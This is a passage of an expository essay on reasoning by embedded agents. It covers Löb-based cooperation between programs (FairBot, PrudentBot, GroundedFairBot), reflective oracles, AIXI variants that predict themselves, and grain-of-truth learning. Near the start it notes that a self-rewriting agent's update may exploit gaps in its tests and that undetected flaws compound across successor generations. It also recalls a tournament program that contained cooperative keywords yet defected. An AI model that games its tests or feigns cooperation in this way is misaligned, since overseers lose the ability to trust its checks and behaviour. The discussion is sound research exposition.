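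Lu's experiments show the trade-off in relying on evidence rather than certainty. A learner identifies a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions, then has to decide when it no longer needs the teacher. One method tested the learner on batches of 252 new questions and dismissed the teacher after a batch with no errors, aiming for an error rate of at most 2%. Another waited until the answers it had happened to receive determined the answer to every possible question. When 99% of the questions came from a limited range of common cases, the statistical method dismissed the teacher in 544 of 600 trials, with an average error rate of about a third of 1% and never more than 2%. The method that waited for certainty dismissed the teacher in only 29 trials, because it seldom met the rare cases it needed.

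The statistical method used an average of about 950 answers per trial. A learner that knew in advance which questions would determine the rule needed at most 16 answers and was certain of the rule in every trial.

Some systems already rely on evidence in this way. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of self-modification but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

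Tests have weaknesses as evidence for self-modification. Lu's 2% limit applies to questions like those in the test, but a dam program may be replaced just before a storm unlike any on record. An update may also exploit whatever the tests leave out, like the slow but correct answers in the series of ten tasks. Small risks also add up over generations. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss, there is only about a 37% chance that a hundred generations in a row are free of such flaws. A proof in a sound theory carries no such risk from one generation to the next, but an agent that requires one may never be able to approve a successor.

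## Two programs that each wait for proof of what the other will do

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from approving a successor that reasons as it does, but it also lets two programs cooperate when each waits for proof that the other will cooperate.

The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

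| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. The players meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. On the standard analysis, both defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

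Now suppose that each player submits a program to play the game. Each program receives the other's source code, and it can obtain its own by Kleene's method. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one. His example, which Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described in the 1980s, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

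```
copy_test(opponent):
    if opponent is the same text as copy_test:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1.

But if one player adds a comment, which the computer ignores, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. An extra space has the same effect. So does reordering the test ("if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"), as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview. He also recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

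A player could give the program a list of acceptable variants, but someone would have to write the list in advance. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise from the text alone every program that behaves like the copy test. The two programs also cannot each run the other, because that leads to the infinite loop that MIRI described.

### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program that looks for a proof about its opponent. They call it FairBot and credit the main result about it to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Their FairBot can search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch's version has a limit of k characters:

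```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    search for a proof, at most k characters long, that
        opponent(FairBot_k) = C
    if there is one:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

If the proof system is sound, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so it never gets the payoff of 0. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will do so, and defects against one that always defects, because it finds no such proof.

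It is harder to predict what two FairBots will do when they play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both must search until they reach the limit, find nothing and defect.

Two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. In later talks to about a hundred computer science students and staff, around 95% predicted that the search would run out, even after five minutes of discussion.

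A proof about the other program can use a general fact about its code instead of following its search step by step, which the usual argument assumes is necessary. Let p(k) be the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both searches will find one and both programs will cooperate, which makes p(k) true. Proving this implication from FairBot's code takes only a few lines, and the proof system can prove it for every k at once.

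Without the limit, Löb's theorem would then give a proof that the two programs cooperate.

The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". The first program's code shows that if B is provable, then A is true, and the second's shows that if A is provable, then B is true. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true, and "A and B" follows by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can therefore be written in different languages. They can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because both contain the arithmetic the argument uses.

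### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The ordinary theorem leaves the same gap here as in the five-and-ten problem, because the proof might be too long for the search to find. Critch closed this gap with the parametric bounded Löb theorem:

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose the theory proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, there is a threshold such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above it.

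"Fast enough" means faster than the space needed to encode proofs about numbers as large as k. Part of this space goes to writing k itself. In binary, k has about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, so a million takes 20 digits and 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333. The rest goes to proofs about proofs. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the theory can also prove that such a proof exists, but this second proof may be longer than n characters. Critch writes E(n) for an upper limit on its length. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of lg k.

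Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems. If so, FairBot easily meets the condition, because its limit is k. Even if the encoding took 10,000 times lg k characters, that would be only about 200,000 characters when k is a million.

The proof follows that of the ordinary theorem while keeping track of lengths. It uses a second, smaller limit, which for FairBot can be √k if E(n) is at most cn for some constant c.

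1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then two FairBots with limit k cooperate".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The theory can then prove, in at most c√k more characters, that ψ(k) has such a proof. Together with what ψ(k) states, this gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate. Its total length is at most √k + c√k plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than k when k is large.
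3. The FairBots would find that proof and cooperate. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, they cooperate. But this is what ψ(k) states, so the theory has now proved ψ(k) for every large k.
4. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters, so for large k the result is shorter than √k. Hence ψ(k) does have a proof of at most √k characters, and by step 3 the FairBots cooperate.

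The limits matter in steps 2 and 4, where the ordinary proof can produce new proofs of any length. The new proof must fit within k characters in step 2 and √k in step 4. Step 4 also shows why the theorem treats k as a variable. One general proof covers every large k, and the length added by applying it to a particular k grows very slowly. If each value of k needed a separate proof, those proofs might grow as fast as the limit.

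When FairBot plays a copy of itself, its proof that its opponent cooperates is also a proof that it will cooperate. It therefore proves what it will return before returning it, without simulating itself. A simulation would have to go through every candidate proof that the search tries, whereas the proof uses only the fact that the program cooperates if the search succeeds.

For large k, Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots both find a proof and cooperate. Without the theorem, it would also seem consistent for both to find no proof and defect, just as the agent that presses whichever button a forecast names has two consistent outcomes.

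Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, but each program's code affects what the other prints. Neither would do better by printing D, because a program that did so would have different code, and the FairBot in the other room would find no proof that it cooperates and would print D too.

### How large the limit must be

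Critch proves that a threshold for k exists but does not calculate it. If k is too small for any relevant proof, both FairBots defect. Suppose, for example, that the fixed part of the proof in step 4 takes 10,000 characters. That proof then fits within √k characters once k is a little over 100 million. A less wasteful choice than √k would lower this figure, and a longer general proof would raise it.

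In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell list ten open problems. One is the question of exact proof lengths. Another is to build two such programs with existing proof software and see whether they cooperate on an ordinary computer, which Critch and his coauthors conjecture is possible.

Trying all texts in order would take far too long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programmers arrange for the right proof to come first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. They can only do this if they know roughly how the opponent is written, so the faster search may work with fewer kinds of opponent.

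Critch also proves that two different programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code, and both limits on proof length are high enough. The programs can also make random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

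### Which proof a program waits for

Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs with large limits on proof length defect against each other. A short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded theorem applies as before and such a proof exists. This happens even though the rule seems friendlier than FairBot's and, if the proof system is sound, never leads a program to defect against one that cooperates with it.

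Critch and colleagues work out what happens when several kinds of program meet a copy of themselves, given a large enough limit.

| What the program tries to prove | If it succeeds | If it fails | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| The opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
| If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
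| If I cooperate, the opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

In every row, the programs take the action for which they required a proof. Löb's theorem itself therefore favours neither cooperation nor defection.

The program in the third row uses the logical "if" that caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem. If it could prove that it would defect, the conditional would follow, and it would cooperate. But an opponent can't exploit this, because when the program cooperates because of a sound proof, both the conditional and its first half are true, so the opponent cooperates too.

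Some pairings were still unsolved in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when FairBot meets the program in the second row, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Both searches would have to end without finding a proof, and it is not clear how to show that neither program can prove that the other's search ends this way. Swapping C and D throughout doesn't settle the question, because the programs' proof checkers don't swap the letters.

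FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They compare these unconditional cooperators to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host sicker but doesn't, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends.

PrudentBot, an alternative to FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

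For the second proof, PrudentBot uses PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom because a FairBot with no limit on its proofs defects only when PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. PA can therefore prove that such a FairBot cooperates, but never that it defects. Whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs exists was also an open problem in 2022.

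FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, meaning that their actions depend only on what is provable about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler modal agents. A modal agent treats two opponents alike if they provably behave alike, whereas the copy test does not. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against a program that always cooperates only if its action depends on how its opponent behaves towards a third program. Both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, so proofs about how they behave towards it cannot distinguish them.

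The actions of modal agents are computable even though the agents search through infinitely many proofs. An existing program works out what any two of them do from the logical form of their rules, without running their searches.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Simulating the opponent

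Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids proofs altogether. His program usually runs its opponent and copies the result, but with a small probability ε it cooperates outright:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs play each other, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain by returning C. Every earlier run then returns C too, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain averages 10 runs, counting the first. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

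The chain ends with probability 1, but it can exceed any fixed number of runs. When ε is 0.1, about one chain in 38,000 is longer than a hundred runs. An agent with a deadline would need a rule for chains that run too long, whereas the FairBot with limit k always finishes within a known time.

GroundedFairBot also sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. With Critch's payoffs and ε at 0.1, a program that always defects gets 3 in a tenth of its games against GroundedFairBot and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. It would get 2 by cooperating. Defecting gives a higher average only if ε is above ½.

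FairBot needs an opponent whose code it can prove things about, and a proof system that has enough in common with the opponent's. GroundedFairBot needs random numbers and enough time to run the opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, while running it is straightforward. Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot simulates itself whenever its opponent runs it in turn, and it avoids an endless regress only because each run may stop at random.

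Each program can use its own random numbers when there are two players, but with three, each program would have to run two others. If ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average, and the number of runs may grow forever.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Suppose the sequence begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, and only 0.05 is below ε. The count is 2, so the program runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened sequences that begin with 0.3 or 0.05. A program whose sequence begins with 0.05 has a count of 0 and acts at once. Every simulation therefore ends, however many players there are. They also have a version that uses separate random numbers, but they prove that programs that rely on simulation without shared random numbers cannot reach every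 outcome that programs like the copy test can.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses Löb's theorem to show that a program that relies on proofs can cooperate with one that relies on simulation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that GroundedFairBot does. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or simulates FairBot and copies its move, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. Therefore, if GroundedFairBot provably cooperates, it cooperates. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that GroundedFairBot provably cooperates, and so both programs cooperate.

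PrudentBot needs a small change because GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. PrudentBot need only require proof that its opponent defects against such a program with at least some set probability, such as 0.9 when ε is 0.1. The copy test, by contrast, defects against all three.

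## An agent whose beliefs include its own policy

FairBot and PrudentBot need to read their opponent's source code. An agent that can't do this has to learn from what it observes, and it will usually be unsure what other agents will do. If those agents are also forming beliefs about it, it needs some beliefs about its own policy too.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, has no beliefs about its own policy. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs that take in its actions and return percepts, possibly using random numbers. A program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each percept, AIXI multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that percept. It then takes the action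 with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing optimally.

If one of these programs describes the true environment, AIXI's predictions about the results of its actual behaviour converge to the correct probabilities. This guarantee doesn't extend to an environment whose behaviour depends on what AIXI itself would do.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Suppose a program gives a probability for the next bit of any sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program can act like the contrary agent by running this predictor at each step and printing the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, however long the sequence gets.

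No program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can print, but AIXI can, so no program can compute AIXI's predictions or, in general, its actions. If AIXI plays a game against a second AIXI, its percepts depend on the second AIXI's uncomputable actions, and none of the programs it considers as possible environments describes the game.

One obvious repair is to have the agent predict its actions the way it predicts its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that people had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. They study an agent called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that print the whole history, including actions. Joint AIXI is still not one of its own hypotheses, because it chooses its actions using a calculation that none of those programs can do. Wyeth and Hutter therefore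 ask what it would learn if an adversary chose the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next reward, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward equals the action. That hypothesis is right every time, so the probability AIXI assigns to the whole run never drops below the hypothesis's starting weight.

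The two agents differ in how they weight their hypotheses. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the rewards badly. If the actions follow no computable pattern, hypotheses that happen to fit the latest actions can keep displacing the one that is right about the rewards.

Some of joint AIXI's programs stop printing, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this, so 0.6 for 0 and 0.2 for 1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, joint AIXI does learn to predict any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions are. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but that question is open. It is also unknown how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions, since it might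 never choose the sequences that mislead it.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A more thorough repair gives the agent and its hypotheses the same computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A device that solved the halting problem only for ordinary programs would not be enough, because it couldn't predict programs that consulted it.

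A question to the oracle consists of a program and a number p, and it means "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, possibly at random. When it randomizes, it does so independently for each query.

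By the recursion theorem, a program can query the oracle about itself. The contrary program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q were less than ½, the program would output 1 with a probability above ½. The oracle would then have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1.
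- If q were more than ½, the program would output 1 with a probability below ½. The oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0.

That leaves q = ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time. In this borderline case the oracle may answer yes with any probability, so there is no contradiction. The two answers need not be equally likely in general. If the program asked whether its probability of outputting 1 was above 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and the program would output 1 the other 30%.

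The following table gives the possibilities for three programs that ask whether their own probability of outputting 1 is above ½.

| What the program does | Probability that the oracle answers yes |
|---|---|
| Outputs 1 whatever the answer | 1 |
| Outputs 1 after yes and 0 after no | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Outputs 0 after yes and 1 after no | ½ |

If an agent sees a forecast of how likely it is to take an action, there may be no correct forecast. The oracle avoids this difficulty by giving the contrary program yes-or-no answers instead of the probability itself. The program could ask further questions to estimate its own probability as closely as it liked, but it could never establish that the probability was exactly ½. Its behaviour therefore depends smoothly on the oracle's probabilities, without the jump that made a correct forecast impossible.

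### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle can easily be right about one program, but it has to be right about all programs at once, and any program may query it about any other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

They start with an arbitrary guess, which assigns two kinds of number. Each question gets a probability that the oracle answers yes, and each program gets a probability that it outputs 1. They then revise the guess by these rules:

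1. If a program has just stopped, its probability becomes 1 or 0, depending on its output.
2. If its next step is an ordinary calculation, it takes the probability assigned to the program that continues from there.
3. If its next step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, it takes the average for the two ways it could continue, weighted by how likely each result is.
4. A question's probability of a yes becomes 1 if the program's probability is above p, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is an acceptable revision.

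A guess is a fixed point if it is one of its own acceptable revisions. In that case, the oracle's answers agree with what the programs do when they receive those answers.

The contrary program shows why rule 4 has to allow any number when the probabilities are equal. On a graph of the revised value of q against the guess, the revised value is 1 for every guess below ½ and 0 for every guess above it. A fixed point is where this graph meets the diagonal line on which the two values are equal. If the graph jumped from 1 to 0, it would miss the diagonal. Because rule 4 allows every value when the guess is ½, a vertical line joins the two levels and crosses the diagonal at ½.

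Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers cases where a guess may have several acceptable revisions. It requires that every guess have at least one acceptable revision, that any average of two acceptable revisions also be acceptable, and that the graph have no gaps of the kind just described. Because there are infinitely many programs and questions, Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of the theorem for infinitely many numbers. The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find one.

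The oracle needs one more rule for programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5. It may give either answer when p is between them, so in effect it can assign the missing 0.2 to either output. This freedom means that a reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem. For example, if a program runs another program *a* and then outputs 1, the oracle answers yes if *a* stops, but it may also answer yes if *a* runs forever.

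### What agents with an oracle do

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that can treat other agents as ordinary parts of its world. To choose between two actions whose expected utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ plus half the difference between the utilities. It asks the oracle whether that probability is above ½ and takes the first action if it is. The agent never has to run the program, so two agents can reason about each other without entering an infinite loop.

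In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player were certain to show heads, the opponent could exploit this, and the first player would then want to switch. With two of these agents, the only consistent oracle answers make each show heads half the time. Each agent asks the oracle which action is better, and the oracle answers at random because both are equally good, so the agents are unpredictable without aiming to be.

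A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, so these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves. Two FairBots cooperate in the same game. The agents with an oracle know at least as much about each other as the FairBots do, but each compares its actions while holding the other's behaviour fixed, and in that comparison defecting always yields a payoff 1 higher.

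### A grain of truth

These agents know from the start which programs they are playing against. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know this can begin with a prior, a starting probability for each strategy its opponent might use, and learn from what the opponent does. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, such players eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each one's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

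The grain of truth condition, that each player's prior covers what the other will do, is hard to satisfy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply to such beliefs is to cooperate until just before a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever. This is a strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. But if the players also consider tit for tat, the best reply may be a strategy that neither has considered, and adding that strategy to their priors changes the best replies again. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the things it has hypotheses about.

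Their solution is to let the hypotheses be all programs that can consult a given reflective oracle. They show that the best reply is then always on the list:

1. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all these programs. A program with the oracle can produce this average, because the oracle fills in the missing probability for programs that never answer.
2. From these predictions, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, since rewards in the distant future count for very little.
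3. If two actions have exactly the same value, no estimate will ever show this, and a program that waited to find out which was larger would wait forever. The agent asks the oracle instead. If the values are equal, either answer is acceptable.

All three steps use only a program and the oracle, so the whole agent is one of the programs it started with. An environment that contains several such agents is also one of those programs, and each agent can have a grain of truth about the others.

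An agent may never find the truth even if it is among the agent's hypotheses. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first, which wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could do so by learning the first's pattern. But each has a prior in which departing from its routine very probably leads to a reward of zero forever, so neither takes the risk and finds out that this belief is false.

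An agent can avoid this trap by Thompson sampling. It picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in any computable game do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches 1, even if none of them knows the rules at first.

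Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the earlier proof did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concerned unknown games and relied on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs and never experiment. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for known, repeated games. Their proof uses a program that obtains its own code by the recursion theorem and queries the oracle about its earlier predictions to make the next one. They also correct the 2016 paper's claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

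### Learning one's own policy from experience

An agent can also use a mixture of hypotheses to predict itself. AIXI finds its best action by searching through everything it might do later, and repeats the search after every percept. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Like AIXI, Self-AIXI assigns weights to possible environments, but it also assigns weights to its own possible policies and updates them by observing its own actions.

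Suppose the agent considers only two policies it might have, "always press left" and "toss a fair coin", and gives each a weight of ½. It then presses left three times, which has probability 1 under the first policy and ⅛ under the second, so the weights become 8/9 and 1/9. The agent now expects to press left next time with probability 8/9 + 1/18, or about 94%.

For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as it expects to. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, even if it had thought that action unlikely. The action becomes evidence about its policy, and its expectations about itself improve along with its behaviour.

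Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among those it considers, so it has a grain of truth about itself. The second is a technical condition on how its performance compares after actions it would not normally take, which they conjecture is nearly always true. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

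The 2023 paper did not identify a large class of policies that would satisfy the assumption about the agent's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle satisfy it. In that setting, an agent can have consistent beliefs about its whole policy, including the part that uses those beliefs.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so learning that it tends to cooperate doesn't change what it expects other players to do, even a copy of itself.

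### Cooperating with a twin

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, so an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about the other agents. If it learns that it tends to cooperate, it gives more weight to universes in which similar agents also cooperate.

They apply this to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as those used for FairBot. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it holds the copy's behaviour fixed.

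The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' paper instead follow evidential decision theory, which means they judge each action by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had taken it. An agent certain that its copy will make the same choice expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the agent believes that, whichever action it takes, the other player will do the same with probability c. It then expects 2c from cooperating and 3(1 − c) + c, or 3 − 2c, from defecting. Cooperating is better if c is more than ¾.

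FairBot's cooperation depends on a proof about its opponent's code, but here cooperation depends only on the agent's beliefs, so the players don't have to show each other their programs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs arise naturally from a preference for simple hypotheses. If two agents have 10,000-bit programs with nothing in common, a description of their universe needs about 20,000 bits for the programs, but if both have the same program, the description needs to include it only once. The agent therefore starts by giving much more weight to universes with similar agents, although it will revise its view if the other player behaves differently from it in the same situation.

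A defender of causal decision theory will reply that the copy's choice does not depend on the agent's, so the agent is giving up 1 unit for the sake of good news. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an embedded agent should take into account the real similarities between its reasoning and others'. Self-prediction alone doesn't settle this dispute, because the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues can also have correct beliefs about themselves and their copies, and they defect.

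An agent that conditions on its own actions also has to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. A sufficiently broad prior prevents this because, for every action, it contains some universe in which the agent takes that action. But if the agent almost never takes an action, its beliefs about that action come from whichever of those universes still have weight. These may be peculiar, such as one in which the agent turns right only after a cosmic ray has damaged it.

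Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a situation in which each agent's policy is its best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and how its behaviour relates to that of others. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition.

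In a subjective equilibrium, an agent's beliefs about its opponent can be false. Suppose an agent believes that its opponent is a copy of it, but the opponent actually cooperates whatever happens. Both cooperate in every round, just as the agent expects, so nothing it sees corrects its belief. It would get 3 by defecting, but it believes it would get 1. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, which requires best responses given the similarities that actually exist. Their guarantee of convergence is for the subjective version.

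### What a bounded agent can use

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a contrary program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes about it, without asking, and do the opposite. This program would involve no chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong. The oracle can avoid being wrong about the contrary agent only because programs have to query it and cannot compute its probabilities.

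Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k, it chooses approximate probabilities for the answers to the first k questions and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that nothing yet contradicts its choices. It then tries to extend these choices to the next question, and changes earlier ones if it can't. For each question, the probabilities eventually converge to the correct ones. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives AIXI with a reflective oracle a practical advantage over ordinary AIXI, since one can stop the procedure at any time and use its current answers.

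But there is no way to tell when an answer has settled. For any stage k, someone can write a program that runs the procedure up to stage k, reads the probability it assigns to a question about the program's own behavior, and does the opposite of what it predicts. The procedure is wrong about this program at stage k, though it will be right later. An agent with a deadline has to stop at some stage, so it will face such programs if they have enough time to run the same procedure.

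Agents also have to agree on an oracle, because many qualify as reflective. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each asks an oracle whether the other will keep left with a probability above ½, and keeps left if the answer is yes. One reflective oracle always answers yes, so both keep left. Another always answers no, so both keep right. With a third, each driver keeps left half the time, and they often collide. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they are certain to collide, although either oracle's answers would have been correct if both drivers had used it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play, and the theory does not explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues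 acknowledge that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

Assuming unlimited computing power also obscures some questions that matter to a bounded agent. Wyeth and Hutter note that it isn't clear how an agent with a reflective oracle would treat opportunities to improve itself. Such an agent can already compute everything its theory requires, so a faster processor wouldn't help it.

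A small, closed group of programs is much easier to deal with. Suppose there are n questions about programs that always stop, and each program asks only questions on this list, at most B times in total. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the problem into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives suitable probabilities for all the answers. The two drivers' problem has two questions, and each program asks one of them once, so the game has six players. General methods for finding equilibria can solve such games, although large ones may take a very long time.

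None of the programs in the group could do this calculation itself. To set up the game, a program would have to work out its own output for every combination of answers, which would mean running itself, and it would never finish. Something outside the group has to find the probabilities and then supply the answers, with fresh random numbers each time. A bounded agent could have correct probabilities for its own next action this way, but it would have to trust a larger system to supply them.

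## A reasoner that learns to predict itself over time

An agent doesn't need a larger system to supply its probabilities if it can accept probabilities that start out poor and improve. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities day by day.

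Many of these statements concern calculations that nobody has done. A person who knows how to calculate π may have no idea whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of doubt because it requires certainty about every logical truth. A bounded reasoner can't meet that standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker one.

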